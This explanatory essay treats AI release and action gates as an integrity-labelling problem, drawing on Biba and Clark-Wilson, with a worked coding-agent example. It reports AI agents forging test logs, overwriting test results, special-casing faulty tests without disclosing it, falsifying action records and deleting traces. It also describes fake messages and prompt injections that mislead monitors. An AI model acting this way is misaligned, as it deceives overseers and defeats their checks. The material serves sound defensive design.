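# How automated AI safety gates should combine evidence that could be forged

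## What a safety gate decides and how forged evidence misleads it

A safety gate is an automated check that decides whether an AI system can proceed to a consequential step. It does this by applying a rule to reports about the system. Software companies have long used similar gates to stop code changes that fail their tests from being merged. Gating an AI system is harder because the system can write code, edit files and compose persuasive text, and it can alter some of the reports before they reach the gate. The rule for combining reports therefore has to handle reports that are deliberately false.

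### Gates on actions and gates on releases

Some gates rule on single actions. When a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself) proposes to delete a branch or upload a file, the gate decides whether to allow it before the command runs. Auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, works this way. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing inside the project need no check, while riskier commands go to a second model. That model makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards "block", and reasons at length only about commands it has flagged. When a command is blocked, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer route. The gate calls in a human only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. *Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a gate with a third answer,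 "ask", for cases where the evidence is incomplete and the action is reversible.

A release gate decides whether a new model or an update reaches users. It runs rarely and can wait days for evidence, but one mistake reaches every user. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) proposes a gate that scores an agent on four dimensions of readiness, combines the scores, and then applies blocking rules that no score can override. The scheme in *Soei* (2026) falls between the two kinds of gate. In it, a coding agent earns levels of autonomy, from suggesting code up to deploying it unattended. The agent automatically drops a level if one of its measurements passes a threshold, for example because of a model upgrade.

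A *signal* is a report that reaches a gate, and its *source* is whoever or whatever produced it. A *pass report* is a signal that the system is safe, and an *alarm* is a signal that it is unsafe. A *false block* stops something harmless, and a *false pass* lets through something dangerous. In Anthropic's measurements of auto mode, the gate blocked 0.4% of harmless commands in a sample of 10,000 real ones and let through 17% of 52 real commands in which the agent had overstepped what its user wanted. The quick first call, used alone, would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless commands and let through 6.6% of the overreaching ones. Anthropic accepted more false passes in exchange for fewer false blocks, and every gate makes some trade-off between the two.

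The last term is the *integrity label*, which records how well a signal's source is protected from tampering, whatever the signal's content. In the design by Zhang and colleagues, a text-reading tool can certify with confidence 0.93 that the words "Pay Vendor A" appear on a screen and still mark the certificate untrusted. The tool has probably read the words correctly, but anybody could have put them there.

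### Five signals about one coding agent

Suppose a company has trained an update to its coding agent, and a gate must decide whether the update replaces the current version. Some users have been trying it early. Five signals reach the gate:

| Signal | Who could forge it | In which direction | Who would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test log that the agent can write to | The agent, or anyone whose planted text steers it | Mostly towards a pass | An agent trained to score well; the team that wants to ship |
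| Results from an evaluation server the agent cannot reach | The server's operators, or an intruder | Either | The team, from a pass; a saboteur, from an alarm |
| Verdict of an AI reviewer that read the agent's own summary | The agent, through the summary | Towards a pass | The same parties as for the test log |
| Anonymous user complaints | Anyone with access to the form | Towards an alarm | A competitor; an attacker who exploits a hole the update closes |
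| Signed human approval | A thief of the signing key, or whoever misleads the approver | Mostly towards a pass | The team; the approver too, if a bonus hangs on the launch |

The test log deserves the lowest label of the five, or close to it. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto et al., 2026) collects documented attacks on coding benchmarks. In one, the agent's code change includes an extra file that overwrites each test's reported outcome, so sound tests yield false reports. The paper's own system, SplitBench, closely resembles the evaluation server in the example. It runs the agent's work in a fresh environment and sends the outputs to a separate grader. Only the grader holds the expected answers, so code that takes over the test environment still cannot forge a pass.

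The researchers then tested SplitBench against adversarial agents that could see all of the grading code but not the answers. It rejected 75% of the completed attempts. None of the successful attempts exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself; most exploited weak tests in the original benchmarks. A well-protected server can therefore issue a genuine report of an undeserved pass. The integrity label covers only whether the report is genuine.

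An honest AI reviewer can still be misled by what it reads. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave coding agents tasks whose visible tests contradicted the specification, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180, each time by writing a special case to satisfy the faulty test. When asked for a final report, agents from three models disclosed the special case in all 55 cheats collected, and an AI judge that read only the reports caught every one. When not asked, Sonnet and the larger Opus mentioned it in none of 52 cheats. An agent's summary can therefore be excellent evidence when the agent is candid, but the reviewer's honesty does not guarantee the agent's candor.

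Complaints are easy to fake, but they may also be the only signal from people doing real work with the update. A low label means only that the gate cannot determine whether a complaint is genuine.

The remaining signal, the signature, looks like the strongest and is easy to overrate. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) points out that a valid signature on any record shows who produced it and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether it is true. People also approve things they have barely read. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among routine permission requests. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the automated gate stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic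 was arguing for its own product. Approving a release is also a weightier decision than granting one more permission in a long session, and users of the same tool reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its requests for single permissions. The 13.6% figure should therefore not be applied to releases unchanged, but it does show that a human signature should not be assumed sound by default.

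### Four kinds of tampering

*Spoofing* means forging, altering or steering a signal so that it gives the reading the forger wants. There are four kinds, and a defence against one can leave the gate vulnerable to the other three or even make one of them worse.

**Inventing a pass report.** This is the obvious kind of forgery, and agents already attempt it unprompted. In July 2026, agents in an internal security evaluation at OpenAI tried to cheat the automated scorer, partly by falsifying the record of their own actions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluation group METR, found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small-scale spoofing. The agents did this because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts for signs of an improper solution, although as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had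 never switched on such a check.

Forged evidence can raise a false alarm that makes the gate block a new version. The judged agent seldom wants this, so designers who think only about a misbehaving model tend to overlook it. Outsiders can have a strong motive, however. Someone who profits from a security hole in the current version gains from every day the gate holds back the repaired one, and a false complaint is an easy way to cause that delay. The more readily a gate blocks on weak evidence, the more effective this attack becomes.

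A forger can suppress a signal by deleting the failing run or by keeping the session from reaching the system that collects records. Signing records does little to stop this. An edited record fails its signature check, but, as Kainan and Hershman note, the signed envelope does not prevent deletion. The agents that METR studied also looked for ways to remove traces of answers they had already obtained improperly. Suppression leaves nothing to label, so a gate needs a separate rule for signals that fail to arrive.

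**Persuading an honest checker.** A forger can mislead a checker by falsifying what it reads, without tampering with the checker or its verdict. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to audit code for vulnerabilities and gave them notes from an analysis tool, some of them false. The models accepted false notes that a missing safety check was present without verifying them, which lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False notes that an existing check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models searched for the check and found it.

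A message that falsely claims authority can also mislead a gate. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) cites a deployment in which an AI monitor scored each action for danger out of ten and paused any action scoring three or above until a human had decided. One fake message from the user cut the average score of a harmful action from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the score fell below three. This may be the hardest of the four kinds to detect afterwards, because the verdict still comes from the right checker, through the right channel, with its signature intact.

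### Why votes and averages fail

Now suppose the update is dangerous because, under some conditions, it sends a user's passwords to an outside address. The evaluation server detects this and raises an alarm. The agent has altered the test log to show a clean run. The agent's summary cites the log, so the AI reviewer reports a pass. The human approver looks at the log and the reviewer's verdict, sees no reason to delay, and signs. No complaints have come in.

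A majority vote approves the update three to one. Averaging approves it too. If the gate scores a pass as 1 and an alarm as 0, and leaves out the silent complaints, the mean is 0.75, which is enough to clear a threshold of 0.7. Both methods count the three passes as separate evidence, although all three come from one log that the agent forged.

The natural fix is to give the server more weight. If it counts double, the average falls to 3/5, or 0.6, and the gate blocks the update. But suppose the company, meaning well, adds two more AI reviewers that read the same summary, and both pass the update. The average is now 5/7, about 0.71, and the update ships. Under averaging, enough extra pass reports can always outweigh an alarm, and the agent can easily produce pass reports. *Right-to-Act* (2026) states this as a small theorem: if a scoring rule lets high scores elsewhere make up for a failed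 condition, no choice of weights will make that condition a true requirement, short of making it a hard constraint.

For a slightly different kind of score, Zabolotnii found exactly when a gate makes the same decisions as a veto rule, under which any alarm blocks. Let each detector *i* give *mᵢ* = 1 for an alarm and 0 otherwise, give it a positive weight *wᵢ*, and have the gate block when the weighted sum Σ *wᵢmᵢ* reaches a threshold τ. If each detector sometimes fires alone, the two rules agree on every case exactly when τ is positive and no higher than the smallest weight (0 < τ ≤ min *wᵢ*). A lone alarm contributes only its own weight, so if that weight is below τ, the veto rule blocks the case but the weighted score lets it through. If every weight is at least τ, any alarm makes both rules block.

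He took his test settings from a software vendor's introductory example, with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6. With these settings, no single alarm can trigger a block. On 63 constructed cases that called for a block, the weighted sum let 56 through. With the weights and threshold tuned in hindsight, it let none through and matched the veto rule in every case, including the same two false blocks. The problem is therefore not addition itself but settings that let low scores from some detectors outweigh a high score from another.

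Those cases were Zabolotnii's own. Both rules did poorly on a second set, which an AI model from another vendor wrote without seeing his gate. The veto and the tuned score each let through the same 35 of 79 faulty changes. Some of the 35 had disputed labels or faults the detectors were never meant to catch. With such cases excluded, 62 faulty changes remained, and both rules missed 16 of them because no detector had fired, which left the rules no alarms to combine.

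For the coding agent, five equal weights of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.2 give the evaluation server its veto, but they also give one to every anonymous complainer. Raising the server's weight to 0.4, cutting the complaints' weight to 0.1 and setting the threshold at 0.4 still lets the server block alone but stops a single complaint from doing so. That seems closer to what the company wants. But these weights come from a judgement about who could forge what, so they are the integrity labels expressed as numbers.

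### Three views on combining the signals

The standard rule in computer security is that a gate with insufficient evidence should refuse unless it has positive grounds to permit. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described this rule in 1975 under the name *fail-safe defaults*, in a survey that Levchenko (2017) reproduces for students in *Principles*. A mechanism that looks for grounds to permit tends to fail by refusing, which people notice quickly, while one that looks for reasons to refuse tends to fail by granting access, which may go unnoticed.

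This settles the default and leaves open which signals count as grounds. There are three views on that.

The first rule is *one-directional*: untrusted evidence may only lower trust. A signal the agent could have forged may change "allow" to "block", but never the reverse. The idea comes from the low-water-mark rule in computer security, which gives anything derived from several inputs the lowest integrity label among them. The reviewer's verdict would then have an integrity label no higher than that of the summary it relied on.

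On the second view, only someone who cannot gain from the decision may raise the trust placed in evidence. This is an old safeguard in accounting, called separation of duties. An approver's signature would therefore count for little if the approver's bonus depended on the launch.

The third view is that a gate should weigh all the evidence together and discount each signal for the chance that somebody forged it. Even the test log would then get a little weight.

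A careful follower of any of the three views would block the update when the server sounds an alarm, but in other cases the views lead to different decisions. Suppose the server reports a pass, the approver signs, and forty anonymous complaints arrive within an hour. Someone applying the first view strictly would block the update. A follower of the second would ask who has the standing to dismiss the complaints, and whether that person wants the launch. A follower of the third would ask how often forty complaints in an hour turn out to be a campaign, and may well let the update through.

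The disagreement is over a few questions. Should a gate ignore evidence the judged party offers in its own favour, even when, as in Ghosh's experiment, the agent's report is accurate? What should it conclude from a missing signal? How much harmless work does a one-directional rule stop, and who bears that burden? If several checkers agree, how likely is it that they all made the same mistake? If a model's developer also tested it, can those results count towards its release at all?

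## Untrusted evidence may only lower trust

The one-directional rule comes from work on military computers in the 1970s. The US Air Force wanted a shared machine that people with different security clearances could use at once, and its existing rules covered only secrecy, or who could read data. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report by Kenneth Biba, addressed who could change it. One of its examples is a database of transport routes across the United States, which has two requirements that a single secrecy label cannot express together. The database cannot be secret because many ordinary programs read it, but hardly anyone should be able to alter it because logistics programs depend on it in a national emergency.

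### Biba's three policies

Biba gave every program and file a second label, its integrity level. He called active things, such as running programs, *subjects*, and passive things, such as files, *objects*. The level of a subject s is written i(s), and the level of an object o is written i(o). All three of his main policies stop a subject from changing an object or calling on another subject above its own level. They differ in what happens when a subject reads an object less trusted than itself.

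In the coding-agent example, the AI reviewer starts at a high trust level, the agent's summary has a low one, and the reviewer enters its verdict in a release record that also has a high level.

Under *strict integrity*, a subject s may read an object o only if i(s) ≤ i(o), and may change it only if i(o) ≤ i(s), where i is the integrity level. This is usually shortened to "no reading down, no writing up". The reviewer therefore may not open the summary and has to work from better-protected material.

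The *ring policy* lets a subject read anything and restricts only writing. Levels never change, so the reviewer reads the summary and then still enters a fully trusted verdict in the release record.

Under the *low-water mark* policy, a subject s may read any object o, but its integrity level then becomes min(i(s), i(o)). After reading the summary, the reviewer drops to the summary's level and can no longer write to the release record, though it can still report its verdict somewhere less trusted.

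Purdue University's *Integrity*, a lecture on the report, sets out what each policy assumes about the subject. The ring policy relies on the subject to produce good output even from bad input. The low-water mark policy allows for bad input corrupting the subject, and relies on the subject only to add no errors of its own. Strict integrity also allows for this corruption, and assumes that a subject can produce data only of a certain level. Some trust in the subject is unavoidable because, although a program cannot leak a secret it has never read, it can write nonsense without reading anything.

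For a language model, the ring policy's assumption is the hardest to justify. The models in Liu and Gao's experiment trusted false notes that a safety check was present, and the ring policy does not protect against that.

Biba proved that the low-water mark also stops a claim from gaining trust as it passes from one party to the next. Suppose subject s₁ reads object o₁ and writes o₂, then s₂ reads o₂ and writes o₃, and so on. After s₁ reads o₁, its level is at most that of o₁. It may write only at or below its own level, so i(o₂) ≤ i(s₁) ≤ i(o₁). The same holds at every later step, so the last object is never more trusted than the first. In the example, the claim passes from the test log through the agent's summary and the reviewer's verdict to the approver's signature, which can be no more trusted than the log, no matter how many honest parties handle the claim.

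Biba nevertheless recommended strict integrity. He complained of the low-water mark's "rather disagreeable behavior" because a program that reads one low-integrity file can lose the right to change files it needs, and must restart to regain it. Young adds in *Modeling Integrity*, a University of Texas lecture, that only strict integrity had much continuing influence.

Designers of language-model agents have gone back to the low-water mark because an agent barred from reading anything untrusted could not read a web page or a bug report. *ClawMMU* (2026), a system that protects agents' stored memories, gives each derived memory the lowest authority among its inputs and lets only the owner raise it. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an experimental feature of the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. In its example, an agent sorts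 bug reports from the public, and an attacker files one containing hidden instructions for the agent. The framework marks the report untrusted as soon as the agent reads it and from then on refuses to run the tool that writes files. The model may well follow the instructions, but the framework refuses whether or not the model notices them.

Biba's complaint also matters less at a release gate, because a company can restart an AI reviewer with an empty context for each update. Human approvers are an exception, since they can't forget a persuasive summary at will.

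### Labels that list the possible forgers

Some designs rank integrity levels from lowest to highest. *Causality Laundering* (2026) uses five levels for agents that call outside tools. From least to most trusted, they are tool descriptions, untrusted tool outputs, trusted tool outputs, the user's input and the operator's instructions. Data drawn from several sources gets the level of the least trusted source.

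If the labels form a line, the designer must rank every signal against every other, and some signals have no natural ranking. The operators of the evaluation server could falsify its results, and the approver could sign dishonestly, so neither signal is plainly safer. A *lattice* allows for this because it is a set of labels with an ordering ≤, read here as "no more trusted than", in which some pairs may be unranked. Any two labels a and b must still have a *meet*, written a ∧ b, which is the highest label no more trusted than either. (They must also have a join, the lowest label no less trusted than either, which the gate does not need.) When the labels form a line, the meet is the minimum. Biba's levels formed a lattice, since each combined a grade, such as "secret", with a set of subject areas, such as logistics or budget control.

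Combining a label with itself leaves it unchanged (a ∧ a = a). Adding more AI reviewers that read the same summary beat the weighted average, but it doesn't work under the meet, because the extra verdicts have the same label as the first one and so add no trust.

A convenient lattice for a gate uses sets of people and systems as labels. *Pifthon* (Ghosal, 2021), a tool that checks how information moves through programs, labels each piece of data with everyone who has influenced it so far and takes the union of these sets when data combine. A gate needs a wider set that includes everyone who *could* have altered the signal, because a forger will not admit to altering it.

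With such labels, a larger set means less trust, so A ≤ B when A contains B. A label no more trusted than A or B must contain both sets, and the smallest set that does is their union. The meet is therefore A ∪ B. (Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the research behind Microsoft's feature, order labels the other way up, so their join does the job of the meet here.)

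Let G be the set of parties that gain from the release. The gate accepts a pass report with label L only if L contains no member of G (L ∩ G = ∅). Suppose the company lists five parties: the agent, the product team, the server's operators, the approver and the public. The agent and the product team gain from a release. A member of the public might too, such as an attacker who knows of a hole in the update, so the company includes the public in G. Suppose also that the server's operators run the AI reviewer, and that nobody has stolen the signing key or broken into the server.

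| Signal | Label after combining | Would a pass report count? |
|---|---|---|
| Test log | Agent, public | No |
| Evaluation server | Operators | Yes |
| AI reviewer that read the summary | Operators, agent, public | No |
| Anonymous messages | All five parties | No, though a complaint counts as an alarm |
| Signature, after reading the log and the reviewer's verdict | Approver, operators, agent, public | No |
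| Signature, after reading only the server's report | Approver, operators | Yes, unless the approver gains too |

The reviewer and the approver both start with acceptable labels and lose them because of what they read. The approver could keep an acceptable label by reading only the server's report, which would be an easy change. A bonus tied to the launch would put the approver in G, and the signature would then fail regardless of what the approver had read.

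The server's row needs justification because the server's result depends on what the agent did in the test. Read literally, the union rule would add the agent to the label, and no test of an agent could ever count. The designer therefore has to trust a grader to read the agent's untrusted output and still report at its own level, as the ring policy allows. The separate grader in SplitBench is a good candidate because it does not rely on the agent's own account of the result. A language model that reads the agent's prose is a poor one. Costa and colleagues offer an intermediate option, in which a second model with no access to tools reads the untrusted text and the system restricts its answer to a fixed format, leaving little room for a planted instruction to pass through.

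### What a forger can still achieve

The complete rule is to allow the update only if every required check has a pass report with an acceptable label and there is no alarm. An alarm blocks the update regardless of its label.

Whatever a forger does to the signals an untrusted party could have altered, the gate is never more permissive than it would be using the trusted signals alone. It ignores pass reports from the alterable signals because their labels are unacceptable, and alarms from those signals can only block. A forger can therefore change the decision based on trusted signals from "allow" to "block", but not the reverse. False alarms can still hold up harmless updates, and a forger who suppresses a genuine alarm can remove the block it would have caused.

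The best argument for the rule is that nobody has to recognise a forgery or estimate how likely one is. This matters because recognition has a poor record. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) compares today's attacks on agents with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of the database query before inserting the user's text, not by getting better at detecting malicious text. For *prompt injection*, the planting of instructions in text that a model will read, the paper cites a study of twelve published defences that worked on or inside the model. Most had reported almost no successful attacks, but attackers who adapted to each defence then beat most of the twelve over 90% of the time.

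AI judges did no better. When Zhang and colleagues tested five versions of a judge built on GPT-5.4, the judges approved between 79% and 99% of unsafe actions. The label-checking gate let no unsafe action through, but it was tested on a different set of 200 tasks, 140 of them unsafe, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Even without that comparison, the judges' approval rates are high enough to keep them out of the final decision.

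Unreliable detectors can still help if they can only lower trust. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) allows a content filter to lower an input's integrity label but never to raise it. A company can then add a mediocre filter without giving a forger a new way to pass the gate, and at worst the filter causes more false blocks.

### Shkolnikov's five invariants

Shkolnikov carried Biba's scheme over to a language model that reads from several channels. Each channel has a fixed trust level, which he calls a ring. From most to least trusted, the rings are the operator's instruction, the user's request, retrieved documents, and results from the web and other tools. Ordinary code outside the model, the *monitor*, enforces five invariants, which are conditions that must hold at every step:

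1. An input's ring comes from outside its content, and anything derived from several inputs takes the lowest ring among them.
2. A ring can rise only through a separate authority token that no input text can forge.
3. An action goes ahead only if the inputs that control it reach a fixed ring.
4. Every value the system writes carries its own ring, so no value can lose its ring by passing through an intermediate step.
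5. The task comes from the instruction on the highest ring present.

The second invariant allows *endorsement*, in which an authorised party raises a label. Biba's policies did not provide for this, a gap that David Clark and David Wilson emphasised ten years later.

The design places no trust in the model. The monitor decides from the rings and ignores how the model behaves, so even a supplier who had trained the model to recognise and evade the defence would gain no authority over actions. This makes the design attractive for a gate when the party it judges may be working against it.

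Shkolnikov proved the invariants by checking every case. This was possible because the monitor reads only the rings of its inputs, not their text, which could vary endlessly. Four rings can label three inputs in just 4³ = 64 ways. He checked 8,729 configurations of inputs and found none in which a lower-ring input changed the task or authorised an action. A short lemma extends the result to any number of inputs. Adding an input can lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it, so lengthening a chain never gives it more authority.

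The company could check its own gate in the same way. With five parties, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible labels. If each of the five signals has one of those labels and reads either pass or alarm, there are 64⁵ (about 1.1 billion) cases, which an ordinary computer can check.

The proof covers the system's actions but not the text the model writes. To protect the text, Shkolnikov had the model rewrite each less trusted input as plain statements with the commands removed, then answer from the cleaned versions, each tagged with its ring. He could measure how well this worked but not prove it. On fresh test cases with an unmodified Gemma 4 26B model, the share of planted instructions that the system resisted rose from 27% to 94%, while the quality of its ordinary answers fell by about 4%. Against attackers who adapted to the defence, the share was 87% (95% confidence interval 70% to 95%), based on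 30 scenarios for each type of attack. No attack triggered an unauthorised action, but in one failure the system wrote a haiku about two characters instead of summarising how they were related.

The defence had a less impressive result when he planted false facts instead of instructions. The share of cases in which the system kept them out of its answer rose from 67% to 82%, but there were so few cases that the difference could be chance. This is his most relevant measurement for a gate, because a forged test result is a false fact. An AI reviewer behind this defence would probably ignore a line in the log telling it to approve the update, but might well believe a line saying that all the tests had passed. The low-water mark keeps that mistaken verdict from authorising the release, but a person who reads the verdict can still be misled.

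### Why lowering a label cannot open the gate

Zhang and colleagues proved a narrower property that needs no enumeration. Their gate keeps a list of conditions for each action. Before a click, for example, the button must exist, match the user's task and come from a safe source. A condition holds if at least one certificate supports it with enough confidence and a trust label from an accepted set. The gate allows the action exactly when every condition holds. The property they proved is that lowering a certificate's trust label can change the decision from "allow" to "block", but never the reverse.

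The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that lowering one label turned a block into an allow. Then some condition lacked an accepted certificate before the change and has one after it. Only one certificate changed, so it must be the newly accepted one, and its new, lower label must be in the accepted set. But the accepted set is *upward-closed*, meaning that if it contains a label, it contains every higher one. The old label was higher, so it was also in the set, and the gate would have accepted the certificate before the change.

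This argument doesn't depend on clicks or screens. The set-based gate has the same property, because smaller sets are more trusted, and if a label contains nobody from G, neither does any subset of it.

Whether lowering a label can open the gate depends on how the gate treats alarms. Zhang and colleagues' gate counts only evidence for an action. Suppose another gate adds up the weights of its alarms and blocks an update when the total reaches 0.4, with a weight of 0.4 for the evaluation server's alarm and 0.1 for an anonymous complaint. If the server's alarm is the only one, an attacker who gets it relabelled as an anonymous complaint cuts the total to 0.1, and the update ships. A one-directional gate avoids this by letting an alarm block whatever its label, which is also why false complaints can block updates so easily.

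Zhang and colleagues add a stricter rule for conditions about where information came from. Such a condition fails if any certificate marks the source as untrusted, even if other certificates mark it as trusted. Lowering a label still cannot help an attacker, but deleting the certificate that marks the source as untrusted can, and the invariant does not cover deletion.

### What the guarantees rest on

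All these results assume that somebody else has assigned the labels correctly. Biba states that his protection holds only to the extent that the levels are right. Narisetty and colleagues call the assignment of labels the trusted base of the approach, and found it under-specified in every system they surveyed. *Kairos* (2026), a monitor that checks an agent's effects on outside systems, requires a policy that names the trusted sources in advance. Microsoft's feature currently treats unlabelled sources as trusted, which reverses the fail-safe default, and Microsoft has asked users whether to change this.

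In one stress test, Zhang and colleagues altered unsafe requests in two ways to get them past the gate. Changes to the content, such as look-alike letters and invisible characters, failed in all 493 attempts. Removing or renaming the data fields that described the content succeeded in 428 of 600. An attacker needs deep access to change those fields, but with that access doesn't have to defeat the gate's logic. The coding agent's labels should therefore be in a store that neither the agent nor the product team can write to.

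The guarantees also require every route to the release to pass through the gate, and every influence on a signal to show up in its label. Routes such as an emergency patch, or a partial rollout that nobody counts as a release, are easy to list. Indirect influence is harder to find. Suppose the agent cannot touch the server's results but can edit a settings file that determines which of two test suites the server runs. Both suites give genuine reports, but the agent can pick the easier one. Narisetty and colleagues note that systems which track only the direct copying of data necessarily miss such influence. The paper on CaMeL, a well-known design for protecting agents, demonstrates two working leaks of this general kind in its own system. Language models make the tracking harder. According to *Kairos*, following individual values through a model's computation remains an open problem, so some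 systems give everything the model produces the lowest label in its context.

The gate itself must be out of the attacker's reach. Biba adopted an existing standard that requires an access checker to see every access, resist tampering, and provably follow its policy. The last requirement is hard to prove for a gate that consults a language model. Progent, a system that checks each of an agent's tool calls against fixed rules, lets a model update the rules as the agent works. Narisetty and colleagues attacked that model by presenting the harmful action as a routine step the user had already authorised. On a small open model, standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time with no defence and 4.2% with Progent. Their attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, but they warn that it may have been weak, since its softer wording also made the agent less likely to obey.

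Zhang and colleagues put the remaining risk into a formula. The probability that an unsupported claim gets an action past the gate is at most

δ_schema + δ_impl + Σ ε_p

where δ_schema is the chance that the list of conditions leaves out one that matters, δ_impl is the chance of a way around the gate, and each ε_p is the chance that the gate wrongly accepts one unsupported condition. If the first two are 0.2% each and three unsupported conditions have a 0.5% chance each, the total is at most 1.9%. The terms simply add, so the bound holds even if the failures are related. It also gives the company something to measure, although δ_schema is hard to estimate, since nobody has a list of the conditions they failed to think of.

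A trusted source can still be wrong. Biba defined integrity as following a set code of behaviour, and said that this implies nothing about the quality of the code. He also expected his policies to do little against honest mistakes. If the evaluation server's tests never exercise the condition under which the update leaks passwords, the server issues a genuine pass report with an acceptable label, and the gate allows the release without violating any theorem in this section. Biba left judgements of quality to an outside body that examines a program before the system trusts it. The company needs someone to examine the server's tests in the same way, for instance by planting a known password leak in a trial version and checking whether the server reports it.

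## Trust may rise only through someone who cannot gain from the decision

A gate that uses only the low-water mark ends up approving nothing, because nearly everything it reads derives from something an outsider or the party being judged could have written. The company made an exception for its grader, without which the evaluation server's report on the coding agent would not count and the gate could never open.

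*PerMIT* (2026), a design that protects agents' stored memories, likewise requires a separate confirmation before an untrusted value can rise.

If trust cannot rise, people must make the decisions. *Skills* are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) argues that if a system cannot verify a skill, it must ask a human before every irreversible action the agent takes with it, and that people who face that many requests soon approve all of them. Agents also get less work done. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) built a system that narrows an agent's permissions each time it hands work to another agent. Across 949 pairs of tasks and attacks, the agents' usefulness fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other, although the system's other checks probably caused part of the loss.

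The alternative is to let trust rise, but only by a fixed route and only through someone with nothing to gain.

### Clark and Wilson's transactions

In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), Clark and Wilson argued that a lattice of levels cannot fully describe integrity. They took their model from commercial data processing, where the main worry is fraud and error rather than disclosure.

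The integrity of commercial records depends on how people change them. In double-entry bookkeeping, a clerk enters each payment in two accounts, so altering one figure alone unbalances the books. Such a paired entry is a *well-formed transaction*, a series of operations that takes the records from one consistent state to another. Integrity also depends on dividing the work. A firm does not let the clerk who orders goods also confirm that they arrived and pay the invoice, since that clerk could then pay for goods that never existed. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* covers a three-day meeting that several computing and security bodies sponsored in October 1987 in response to the paper.

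Clark and Wilson's model separates protected records, called *constrained data items*, from raw input. Only a certified program, called a *transformation procedure*, may change a protected record. A separate program, the *integrity verification procedure*, checks that the protected records are in a valid state. The system also keeps a list of *access triples*, each naming a user, a procedure and the records that the user may run it on.

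Before anyone uses a procedure, a certifier must establish that it always leaves valid records valid. Trust rises in the model when a procedure converts raw input into a protected record. Such a procedure must handle every possible input correctly, either converting it or rejecting it. Each procedure also logs enough to reconstruct what it did. Only the certifier may change the list of people who can run the procedure, and the certifier may not run it.

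For the coding agent, the test log, the agent's summary and the anonymous complaints are raw input. The company could protect three sets of records with these triples:

| User | Certified procedure | Records it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Server's operators | Test a named build and record the result | Test results |
| Complaints analyst from outside the product team | Try to reproduce a complaint and record the finding | Open alarms |
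| Approver | Approve a build that has a pass and no open alarm | Release record |

No triple includes the agent or the product team. Every night, a verification procedure checks for any release that lacks a test result for the exact build released, or whose approver is not on the list.

Clark and Wilson's model fixes a weakness in Biba's levels. In Biba's scheme, a highly trusted approver may write anything in the release record, including an approval for a build that nobody tested. Under Clark and Wilson's model, the approver can only run the approval procedure, which rejects untested builds. Even a thief with the approver's signing key could release only a build that had already passed its tests.

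Under the model, if the company receives forty complaints in an hour, they block the update until the analyst has tried to reproduce the problems they describe. Dismissing an alarm raises trust in the update just as much as accepting a pass report does, so the product team is not allowed to dismiss the complaints. If thirty-eight of the forty describe the same crash, one attempt to reproduce it is enough for all thirty-eight.

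The requirement to handle every possible input is the hardest to meet. A procedure that reads a fixed-length build identifier can meet it, but nobody knows how to show that a language model reading free prose does. The analyst's certified procedure should therefore depend on whether the crash occurs in a clean environment, not on how convincingly the complaint describes it.

People with separate duties may still share a motive, for example if the operators and the approver all receive a bonus when the update ships. The stricter version of the rule keeps everyone in G, the set of parties that gain from the release, out of any triple that can help open the gate. In a small company that may leave nobody, which is one reason to bring in outside evaluators. Dividing duties also does not prevent disinterested checkers from making the same honest mistake.

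### What the check must establish

*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) defines endorsement as treating information as more trustworthy than the information that influenced it. Endorsement changes a value's label but not the value, so it is no more reliable than the check that precedes it.

Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, give a simple example. A service holds old and new data and must not release the new data before an embargo ends, so it compares the time of each request with the end of the embargo. If the requester supplies that time, anyone can get the new data early by giving a time after the embargo ends. Under a different policy, the requester may name any time in the past, so the program can check that the time is in the past, endorse it, and continue. The endorsement is justified because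 every value that passes the check is acceptable under the policy, no matter who supplied it.

The gate can check some of the agent's claims this way. If the agent states which build it wants released, the gate can compare its identifier with that of the build the server tested. If they match, it does not matter that the statement came from the agent. But if the agent claims that every test passed, the gate cannot verify this by examining the claim. The server would have to run the tests again, and the gate would then rely on the server's result instead of the claim.

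A second language model is usually a bad endorser. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer by reading its screen and sometimes needs to use a value it found there, such as the name of a software package. Asking another model whether this is the right package is unsafe, because an attacker can publish a package whose name claims it is the right one, and that claim could sway the model's answer. The design instead uses endorsement routes in which an attacker can make an endorsement fail but cannot get a value of their choice accepted. By this standard, the AI reviewer that reads the agent's summary cannot endorse the update.

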